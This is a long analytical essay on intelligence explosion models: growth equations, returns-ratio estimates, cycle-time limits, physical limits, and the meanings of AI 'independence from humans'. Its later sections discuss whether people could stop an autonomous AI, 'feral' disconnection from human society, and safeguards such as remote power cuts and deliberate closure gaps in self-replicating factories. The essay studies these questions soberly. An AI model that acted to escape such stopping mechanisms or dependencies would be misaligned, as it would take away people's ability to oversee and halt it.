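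Suppose a is 6 and half the gain survives, for a realised gain of 3. If σ is 2, the reproduction number is 1.5 and improvements build on one another. If σ is 4, the number is 0.75 and they fade. In Burtsev's basic model, extra money or computing power speeds up progress in both cases but doesn't change the reproduction number. A well-funded laboratory can therefore advance rapidly while below the threshold, and a poorer one can pass it before anyone notices an acceleration.

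A system that passes the threshold can also fall back below it. In Burtsev's example, σ starts at 2 and grows without bound as technology approaches the limit of its current paradigm. If the realised gain stayed at 3, the reproduction number would fall below 1 after technology had gone a third of the way to that limit. An industry can be above the threshold even when every laboratory in it is below the threshold on its own, because improvements spread between laboratories. Burtsev does not estimate where AI stands now, and his numerical scenarios are illustrations.

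### Where the exponent comes from

Recent estimates start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β is positive and accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

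With a constant number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. Steady growth needs a growing number of researchers, which Jones's model takes as given. Economists therefore call the model "semi-endogenous".

AI could bring the researchers inside the loop. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that A measures how efficiently they use computing power. With a fixed amount of computing power C, the amount of research labour is then L = C·A. Substituting this into the equation gives

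dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

This is the growth equation again, with k = δ·C^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which means the extra researchers speed up progress more than the harder problems slow it down. If improvements feed back immediately, Burtsev's reproduction number here is λ/β.

Some of the literature uses the letter r for the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent. Growth accelerates when either is above 1, but the ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly. A ratio of 1.25 means an exponent of 1.1 if λ is 0.5, and 1.2 if λ is 1. If efficiency were tripling every year at the start, it would reach infinity in about nine years with the first exponent and about four and a half with the second.

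The ratio λ/β is useful because people can estimate it from history. When efficiency, A, grows at a steady rate, the growth of research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, the ratio is 1.

Ord adds that a model like this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but not necessarily in its intelligence. He regards it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making better AI researchers.

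### Estimates of the threshold

Published estimates of the returns ratio lie on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 in 2025 by dividing the pace of software progress in several fields by the growth of research inputs. Other estimates draw on computer chess (Ege Erdil and colleagues, 2024), computer vision (Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025), and both vision and language models (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025).

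| Study | Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but all the ranges extend below 1 except those for language models and for Eth and Davidson's several fields. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the evidence from Erdil and colleagues as inconclusive but accepts that returns could be high enough for hyperbolic growth. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence.

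In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, consider the higher figures. They calculate that if AI did all AI research and the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

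This assumes that no other input runs short, but computing power for experiments might. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software progress alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers may learn little about large models from small experiments, although they already extrapolate from very small ones. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

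#### The loop as it works now

The returns ratio describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is today, while humans are still part of it. They multiply three quantities, whose product must exceed 1. The first is the returns ratio, which they put at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The second is how much research effort rises with AI capability. The third is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, which is about 6.5 when they measure capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

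One more point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product of 6.5 and 9% is about 0.6, below the required 1. This suggests that the present acceleration would not last if computing power and staff stopped growing, though they think the loop is getting stronger.

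The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling each year, but also list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If tenfold is right and their other figures hold, the requirement drops from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would already be enough. At 2.5-fold, the requirement rises to about 18%.

The 9% is also uncertain, because it relies largely on self-reports. In a METR survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four times. No laboratory has published how it divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, so nobody can properly measure the growth of research effort.

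#### Two thresholds instead of one

Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because that implies enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

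Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns ratio, and the acceleration sustains itself only if both ratios exceed 1.

Tadepalli starts with the fall in the computing power that AI models need to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Combining this with three other estimates gives efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort over time therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed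 to keep the pace constant.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of this growth to software. Tadepalli then converts horizons into a share of research tasks, using how long the tasks in METR's collection take people. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting ratio is 3.45.

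Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Returns ratio | Baseline | Middle 95% of draws | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. It is the share of draws that pass, and the ranges come from past data and simplifying assumptions. The finding that efficiency is the weaker side is firmer, since it holds in 80% of the draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. That rate also determines whether the loop passes Cunningham and colleagues' test.

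The two results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually sustain itself if both kinds of progress continued at their recent rates. In Tadepalli's model, any acceleration leads to a mathematical singularity because the model uses powers of A throughout. Ord's counterexample shows that this depends on the form of the equation.

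None of these thresholds applies directly to technology in general, which is the subject of Smart's definition. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become very good at the narrow skills that speed up AI research without improving equally at other useful work. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster while the rest of the economy hardly changed. A wider loop could also run through the whole economy. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing power, so an input from outside the laboratory can be part of the loop.

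### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks that arguments for an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions nobody has justified. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with machines would not help, because the problems themselves get harder.

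Jones's model already includes this effect as β, so the question is whether β is larger than λ. Thorstad's own example suggests that it need not be. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell 18-fold, so effort must have risen about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, to keep progress steady. The returns ratio was therefore about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings in transistor counts, even though ideas got harder to find.

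Thorstad's stronger argument is about how long such returns can last. The singularity he criticises requires growth over many orders of magnitude, and evidence from one period cannot show that growth will continue that far. All the estimates above have this weakness, because they come from a few years or decades of data and the models then hold λ and β constant over a much larger range. If β rises above λ along the way, the acceleration ends.

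Bottlenecks could also end this growth. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time becomes negligible and the last tenth stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect "growth spurts" that stall once AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. Chess and Go are weak examples because the Elo ratings used to measure players are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. His argument is stronger for tasks such as weather prediction. It matters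 less for models like Jones's, which depend on the number of AI researchers rather than how clever each one is.

### S-curves and new substrates

An autocatalytic reaction follows an S-curve because it uses up its raw material, and a technology might do the same. A famous formula for world population, published in 1960 by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, shows the danger of extrapolating past growth. It fitted the historical figures but gave an infinite population for 2026, when the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

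The formula had a plausible mechanism. As the economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993, more people have more ideas, and better technology can feed more people. But technology's effect on population growth weakened around 1970, when people in many countries were getting richer and having fewer children. Growth slowed without the population reaching any physical limit, so a good fit to the past and a convincing mechanism were not enough to show that the feedback would last.

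Ord accepts that a ceiling, or something else, would stop a real process before it reached infinity, but he thinks a hyperbolic equation can still be a good model for part of the way. Whether the change could meet Smart's definition depends on how high the ceiling is. In the example with r = 1.5, A doubles about every 25 days when it has reached 100 times its starting level, and about every six hours at a million times. A ceiling just above 100 times the starting level would rule out anything close to instantaneous change, but one far above a million times might not.

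Smart answered the S-curve objection in 2001. He accepted that each technology has limits, and expected the miniaturisation of integrated circuits to reach its limit around 2010. But he called arguments from these limits "astonishingly irrelevant" to information processing as a whole, which he said moves to a new substrate whenever the old one is exhausted. He pointed out that over the previous century computers had moved from mechanical parts to electromechanical ones, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He saw the same pattern in the longer sequence from molecules to genes, neurons, ideas and machines.

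Smart's claim implies that computers should have begun moving to a sixth substrate around 2010, but they did not. He was right that the expected limit would not stop progress, but engineers got past it by improving integrated circuits. According to Thorstad, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, which is still a doubling every two years.

A series of S-curves can add up to exponential growth if each new substrate brings the same multiple of improvement after the same interval. For growth to be faster than exponential, the intervals have to shrink or the improvements have to get larger. The intervals have not been shrinking. Computers have used integrated circuits for about 60 years, longer than they used vacuum tubes and separate transistors combined.

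Smart has a better defence in software, which can let the same chips do more. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This fits Smart's broader claim that each computation needs less and less matter and energy. But using less per computation doesn't limit the total used. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of power or capital could slow this growth.

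Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, so Thorstad expects similar limits to return. Computing has overcome its limits so far with the help of far more researchers, money and electricity. Its record therefore supports Smart's claim that growth can continue, but it is not evidence that growth can sustain itself.

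## How short one cycle of improvement can become

A feedback loop can speed up by improving more in each cycle or by finishing each cycle sooner. The growth equation dA/dt = k·A^r doesn't separate the two, because in it every small gain feeds back immediately. In practice, someone has to design, build and test a better machine before it can help with the next one, and the cycle time is the calendar time this takes.

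### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The best-known argument for shrinking cycles comes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) reprints in part. Yudkowsky observed that computing speed doubled every two years. He argued that once AI systems running on those computers did the research, speed would double "every two subjective years of work", meaning years as the researcher experiences them. An AI system running twice as fast gets through two subjective years in one calendar year. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

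Robin Hanson replied to an early version in a mailing list post, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996). He objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show why each doubling would still take two subjective years. The first objection does little to weaken the argument, because the series needs researchers to think faster but not to be cleverer. The second is more serious, since research tends to get harder.

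Suppose each doubling takes m times as much work as the one before. The researchers are also twice as fast each time, so each cycle lasts m/2 times as long as the previous one. If m is below 2, the cycles still shrink and the whole series takes 2/(1 − m/2) years, which is eight years for m = 1.5. If m is exactly 2, every cycle takes two years and growth is merely exponential. Thorstad's figures for semiconductors, an 18-fold rise in research effort over 21 doublings, give an m of about 1.15. At that rate, if extra effort and extra working time are interchangeable, the series takes about 4.7 years instead of four, which delays Yudkowsky's end date by about eight months.

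The more doubtful assumption is that the whole cycle consists of thinking. If only 18 of the first 24 months are design work, and making the chips takes the other six months however fast the designers think, the cycles last 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and approach six months instead of zero. Ten doublings then take about eight years instead of just under four, and the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue.

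The argument also depends on the researchers themselves running on the improved computers. Better computers help human engineers but don't make them think faster. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an online essay, imagines Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998 and rejects the idea that their progress would drop back to the 1998 pace.

The mathematician and AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument eleven years before Yudkowsky. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he assumed that the price of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once machines had doubled the size of the research community. If c is the size of that community, with the human part counted as 1, x the computing power a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on machines, his equations are

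dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c, with A = (ln 2)/4.

More researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more researchers. For any positive rate of spending, R, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. If yearly spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, this happens in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount.

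Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity his equations produce and took it as a sign that they stop being valid. He expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. Ord credits him with the series of two years, one year and half a year, but in Solomonoff's 1985 essay progress accelerates because there are more researchers, while in Yudkowsky's version the researchers get faster. Solomonoff's equations also have no cycle time, since machines join the research as soon as someone pays for them.

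### Why a singularity needs cycles of almost no length

Ord's main result applies when each cycle takes time. Aₙ is the level of technology after n cycles, and Tₙ is the duration of cycle n. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so A can become infinite only after infinitely many cycles. Those cycles fit into a finite time only if the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a runner's path into infinitely many ever-shorter stretches.

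The condition requires the cycle time to approach zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. If the nth cycle lasts 180/n days, the first four last 180, 90, 60 and 45 days. The sum of these times grows without limit, so only finitely many cycles are complete by any given date. If the nth cycle instead lasts 180/n² days, the first four last 180, 45, 20 and about 11 days, and infinitely many cycles fit into about 296 days.

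A singularity also requires the gains to add up to infinity. They can shrink from cycle to cycle, as long as their total has no upper bound. Ord proves that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient, and that greatly exceeding one can't make up for failing to meet the other. In one of his examples, each cycle multiplies A by 2 to the power A, but the cycle times follow 1/n and there is no singularity. In another, each cycle adds only 1/n to A, but the cycle times follow 1/n^1.01, which shrinks slightly faster, and A reaches infinity.

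Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², if A starts at 1 and time is measured in weeks, A becomes infinite after one week. If the same feedback works in weekly steps instead, with A² added at the end of each week, A is 2 after the first week, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, but it never becomes infinite. Once cycles have a minimum length, all faster-than-exponential growth stays finite, which was a narrow exception in the continuous equations.

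Cycle time is also different from doubling time. In the weekly example, the doubling time falls toward zero, with A doubling about 11 times in the fifth week alone, but each cycle still takes seven days. Ever-shorter doublings, which METR's time horizons might show, are therefore not evidence that cycles are getting shorter.

Whether cycle times have a lower limit depends on how people and machines build things, so Ord's mathematical theorem can't settle it. Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Once they stop shrinking, growth becomes linear if each cycle adds a fixed amount, and exponential if each adds a fixed percentage.

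Ord finds the exponential case plausible and describes how an intelligence explosion might then unfold. At first, humans do all the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, the cycle time falls toward machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the cycle time can fall no further, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, AI approaches some upper limit on its capability and improvement slows.

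### A worked example

Suppose the first cycle takes 180 days and each later one takes half as long. With no lower limit on cycle length, the series 180 + 90 + 45 + … adds up to 360, so infinitely many cycles are complete by day 360. If no cycle can take less than seven days, the first five still take 180, 90, 45, 22.5 and 11.25 days, about 349 days in total. The sixth would have taken less than six days without the limit, so it and every later cycle take seven days each.

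If each cycle improves A by 10%, starting from 1, A is only 1.77 on day 360, when the unlimited series reaches infinity. After that, A grows by 10% a week, doubling every 51 days, and reaches about 280 two years after the start. If each cycle added a fixed 0.1 instead, A would grow linearly and reach only 6.9 by then.

The lower limit has little effect on how long the cycles keep shrinking, but a huge effect on what comes afterwards.

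| Shortest possible cycle | Cycles stop shrinking on | Doubling time after that | A after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | day 0 | 3.6 years | 1.5 |
| 30 days | day 315 | 218 days | 4.6 |
| 7 days | day 349 | 51 days | about 280 |
| 1 day | day 359 | 7 days | about 5 quadrillion |
| none | never | none | infinite on day 360 |

The seven-day case and the unlimited case are identical until day 349. Someone who fitted a curve to every cycle up to then would predict a singularity on day 360 in both cases, but it would happen only in the unlimited case. To tell the two apart, one has to know what each cycle consists of.

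Burtsev derives a similar limit in a different way. In his model, an extra improvement helps to produce further improvements only after a delay τ. However much research a laboratory does, the growth rate of this effect can't exceed ln R/τ, where R is the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and Burtsev's reference delay of half a year, the effect grows by at most half in each cycle and takes at least ten months to double. More money and computers can bring the laboratory closer to this limit, but only a shorter delay can raise it. With a delay of a week, the effect could double in 12 days.

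### What stops a cycle from shrinking

The lower limit depends on the slowest step that a loop can't do without. Software, chips and factories have very different slow steps.

#### Software

The shortest cycles are in software. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools and instructions, and Ord estimates that this cycle takes seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model on large amounts of data, takes months.

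Loops that take a few seconds are too narrow to drive an intelligence explosion by themselves. A fixed model that keeps redesigning its scaffold may find some improvements, but Ord expects it to run out of them soon. The model itself then has to improve, which takes a training run and experiments to find out which changes are worth including.

AI systems could also make training faster. Ord discusses a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which each system finds changes that let the next one train and run slightly more quickly. The cycle time would then fall with every new model until it reached some minimum. But a method that halves the computation needed can produce either the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time. The computing power used for leading models has kept growing, so developers have mostly chosen better models. Their cycles may remain long even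 as software becomes much more efficient.

Burtsev assumes a half-year delay, which he considers plausible, and 0.3 years for a closed laboratory with fast internal development. Better figures would have to come from the companies. Ord suggests that governments require the leading laboratories to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models are trained on problems with checkable answers.

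#### Chips

Designing computers faster does not speed up their manufacture. Hutter points out that even if AI systems supply all the blueprints, physical machines still have to make the computers. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of processing steps, which take months in today's factories.

The length of the cycle depends on what the designers change. A better chip for an existing manufacturing process needs a new design and a production run. A new process may also need new equipment. The smallest features on today's chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength. Ord's example of a cycle that takes decades is designing a successor to this technology.

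Chips have nevertheless improved much faster than that. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025), estimates that the computing power AI chips provide per dollar doubles about every two years. This is possible because the cycles overlap. Some engineers refine the current process while others develop the next two, so a new generation can arrive every few years even though each takes much longer to develop. But the overlap weakens the feedback from one generation to the next, because the people designing one generation can't use the chips of the generation just before it.

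#### Factories, robots and power

The industrial loop is the widest because it includes the machines that make other machines. Robots could build factories that produce more robots, which could then build power stations and more chip factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect this loop to start later than the software loop and run more slowly. By their estimate, robot technology currently doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms take a year or less. The delay before new robots can help make more robots is also longer, because each robot needs metal, motors and an assembly line, while a company can copy a finished AI model onto any suitable computer.

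| Loop | Time for one cycle | Current doubling time of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Software | seconds for scaffolds, months for pretraining | a year or less |
| Chips | decades for a new kind of lithography, less for a new design | about two years |
| Robots and factories | longer than for software | perhaps one to four years |

Construction can hold back the software loop too, because more capable AI may need more data centres and electricity. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligent AI needs 100 times as much computing power as the first AI with broad human-level competence. The available computing power starts at twice what that first AI needs and grows continuously at a rate of 25% a year, or about 28% from one year to the next. The remaining fiftyfold growth therefore takes almost 16 years, although the software would be ready in under 12. All these numbers are assumptions,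 but the calculation shows how a loop with short cycles can be delayed by one with long cycles.

Construction could become faster than it is today. Bacteria copy all their own machinery in as little as 20 minutes, so physics does not require a system to take years to reproduce itself. Hutter summarises a more optimistic estimate that Hanson based on economic history. The world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The first transition sped growth up about 280-fold and the second 60-fold. Dividing 15 years by the same factors gives 20 days and three months, and Hanson thought that an economy run by machines might double every month or even every week. Two earlier transitions are weak evidence for predicting a third, and the estimate does not include a way to build a power station that quickly.

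### Physical limits

Even if engineers overcame all these delays, physics would still limit how short a cycle could be. Mathematicians have described machines that perform each step in half the time of the one before, and so complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Hutter notes that some physical theories, taken in isolation, allow this, but that modern physics as a whole poses severe barriers.

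The speed of light is one limit on how short a cycle can become. In Yudkowsky's series, the 57th doubling would take less than a nanosecond, and light travels only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. A signal could not cross an ordinary computer in that time, let alone carry a new design to a factory. If every cycle has to involve the whole machine, enlarging the machine makes the shortest possible cycle longer. A signal needs about 0.04 seconds to pass through a computer the size of the Earth.

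Physics also limits how much a given amount of matter can compute. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations per second. Hutter puts the human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. The two kinds of operation are not quite the same, but Lloyd's limit is more than 110 doublings above Hutter's estimate.

Hutter distinguishes two ways computing power could grow. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is turned into more and more efficient computers, until it reaches the best arrangement physics allows. In an outward explosion, more and more matter is turned into computers of the same efficiency. This growth can't spread faster than light, and it ends when no accessible matter is left. Because neither explosion can go on forever, Hutter concludes that the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity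 in the strict mathematical sense. But he thinks turning the whole planet into optimal computers would be a reasonable approximation to one.

### What the cycle time has to be compared with

Smart's definition does not require infinitely many cycles, so the cycle time need not approach zero. The physical limits easily allow such a singularity, since 0.04 seconds is less time than a person needs to press a button, but the practical limits could rule it out. If every important improvement had to wait for a new power station, people would have years to follow each step.

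A short cycle is not enough by itself. If a weekly cycle improved technology by only 0.1%, doubling would take more than 13 years. A six-month cycle could produce a system a thousand times better than the last, and the change would come as a sudden jump when the new system went into use. But people would then have six months before the next jump, so the process as a whole would not outpace them in the way Smart describes.

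The time a change takes is therefore the cycle time multiplied by the number of cycles it requires. Whether the change is effectively instantaneous depends on how this compares with the time the observer needs to respond. In the worked example, with cycles at their lower limit of a week and a 10% gain from each, a tenfold improvement takes 25 cycles, or just under six months. Someone who can respond within a day could keep up with every cycle, but if a parliament needs two years to pass a law, technology would improve about 20,000-fold between the first draft and the final vote.

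## What independence from humans means

People can also limit how short a cycle gets. If an engineer has to choose each experiment and a manager has to approve it, the cycle takes at least as long as those two decisions. Later versions of Smart's definition remove this limit by defining the change as autonomous, or independent of humans. But "independent of humans" has at least four meanings, and a process can be independent in one sense while depending completely on people in another.

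### Labour, direction, stopping and upkeep

A process is independent in labour if no step of its improvement loop needs human work. It is independent in direction if people don't choose its goals or decide which improvements it keeps. It is unstoppable if people cannot halt it. It is independent in upkeep if people don't build, repair, power or supply the machines it runs on.

Chou describes an example from Smart's Stanford talk in which an algorithm got a model wing to fly after three hours. The wing was mounted on a pole and driven by electronic muscles. The system was independent of humans only in labour, in the sense that nobody had to work out the wing's movements by hand. People had still chosen flight as the goal, built the equipment and supplied the electricity, and they could switch it off at any time.

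Competition over technology may be the opposite case. Vinge argued in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it would only let someone else get there first. If he was right, people do all the work, but nobody can stop the process or choose its overall direction, although each laboratory chooses its own. Whether people can stop something therefore depends on which people we mean. A company can end its own project and a government can ban projects on its territory, but Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government feared the result.

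A factory that copies itself would combine the senses of independence in another way. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, proposed such a factory for the Moon. It would need very little human labour or repair, but engineers on Earth would reprogram it to suit changing human needs and could cut its power with a remote signal.

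| Process | Human labour in the loop | Direction | Can people stop it? | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm that learns to fly a wing | none | people choose the goal | yes | people |
| Technological competition, as Vinge saw it | people do the work | nobody chooses it overall | no | people |
| AI that does all AI research in today's data centres | none | people or AI | yes, while people control the power supply | people |
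| NASA's proposed lunar factory | very little | people, by remote control | yes | mostly the factory itself |

People can delegate work and still keep the power to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that they may keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They can also lose this power while the off switch still works. If hospitals, banks and power grids all relied on one system, turning it off might do more harm than any government would accept.

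### What Smart's words cover

Smart's description of autonomy covers labour, direction and upkeep, but not whether humans could stop the technology. According to Chou, Smart expected each generation of technology after 2050 to be more "self-regulating, self-provisioning, self-repairing, self-directing, self-generating" than the last. Self-provisioning and self-repairing machines need less human upkeep, and self-directing ones need less human direction. Self-generating technology would produce its own successors without human labour.

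Smart thought the inner workings of this technology would become "increasingly opaque" to human observers, but that safety and oversight would then be among humanity's central concerns. One of his closing questions was about "our control options for accelerating and ever more autonomous computation", so he probably did not take autonomy to mean that people had no control.

These descriptions all use "more" or "increasingly", so they describe a trend without a threshold. Only the later version that Danaylov quotes includes a threshold, with technological change becoming "fully autonomous in its self-development". This covers labour and probably direction. It less clearly covers upkeep, because a program could do all of its own development while people maintain the building it runs in.

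Accelerating Change 2004 claims that each generation of computers depends less on humans. This is plausible for manufacturing, since machines do most of the work in a chip factory and each transistor has needed less and less human labour. It was not true of the work of improving chips, because sustaining Moore's law took more research effort with each doubling of the number of transistors.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

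In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), the philosopher David Roden gives a more exact account of technology that has become independent of human society. He starts from a network he calls the Wide Human, made up of biological humans and their languages, laws, cities and machines. Something belongs to this network as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to it in some way, as domestic animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes do.

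In Roden's sense, a biological or artificial descendant of the network becomes posthuman when technical change takes it out of the network. Its own descendants are posthuman too. Roden compares leaving the network to going "feral" and describes it as gaining the capacity to function and replicate without human society.

This independence concerns upkeep, and it must hold along the whole supply chain. A computer that gets its electricity from an automated power station still belongs to the network if people maintain the power station. Roden judged that the AI of his time was not independent because people had to build and maintain it, and other human artefacts had to power it. The same is true of AI systems in 2026, however much research they do.

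Roden's formal definition is looser than his description of posthumans as feral. Under the definition, a program that took computing power from the network and gave nothing back would no longer meet both conditions for membership, so it could count as posthuman even though it would stop working as soon as people stopped maintaining the computers. The feral description excludes such a program and is more useful for interpreting Smart.

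Disconnection also doesn't imply speed. Roden expects it could happen gradually, and slowly compared with a human lifetime. A population of machines that maintained and copied themselves, but doubled only once a century, would be fully disconnected, yet its growth would be far from instantaneous. People might also still be able to destroy a disconnected system.

In *Disconnection at the limit*, Roden (2018) later described disconnection as "agential independence". This brings his account closer to independence in direction, but the account then depends on what counts as an agent, and Roden denies that analysing the concept is enough to settle that.

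People depend on technology as well. Roden points out that people can calculate with arbitrarily large numbers only because they learn written numerals and methods such as long division. Machines could therefore become independent of people long before people can do without them. People would then be able to switch the machines off, but doing so would seriously harm people themselves.

### The closure ratio

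The NASA study treated upkeep as an engineering problem. It started with a machine that John von Neumann had imagined, surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine follows instructions on a tape to pick up parts, test whether each is the one it needs, and join them until it has built a copy of itself. It then copies the tape and switches the new machine on.

Von Neumann's machine doesn't have to make its parts, which are already fairly complex when it gets them. The study team considered an extreme case, a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. Almost all the work of making the second robot has happened elsewhere.

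Freitas and Gilbreath call this the problem of closure. A system has closure if it can supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs to operate. The closure ratio is the share of these that it supplies itself, measured, for example, by mass. The ratio would be close to zero for the robot with the fuse and 100% for a factory that needed nothing from people.

A small gap in closure can change a system's growth from exponential to linear. The proposed lunar factory starts from a "seed" of 100 tons and can replicate its own mass in a year. Suppose it makes 96% of each copy and the remaining four tons must come from Earth. If rockets can deliver 40 tons a year, people can supply parts for at most ten new factories a year. The number of factories doubles each year for the first four years, from one to 16, and then rises by only ten a year. Reaching a thousand takes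 a little over a century, compared with ten years at full closure.

Measuring closure by mass can also make a factory look more independent than it is. The missing 4% might be computer chips, which are light but very hard to make. A factory that produced 99.9% of its mass but no chips could not build a working copy of itself.

Gaps in closure can also be deliberate. The study mentions a "mule" factory, which makes goods but lacks some software or process it would need to replicate. Its owners keep control because it depends on them. The study's other safeguards are a built-in limit on the number of copies and a remote signal that cuts the power. Cutting the power would be comparatively easy because a factory generates its energy in one place, whereas every cell of a living body produces its own. The team was less confident about self-replicating machines weighing between 100 kilograms and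 ten tons, which might be hard to stop once there were many.

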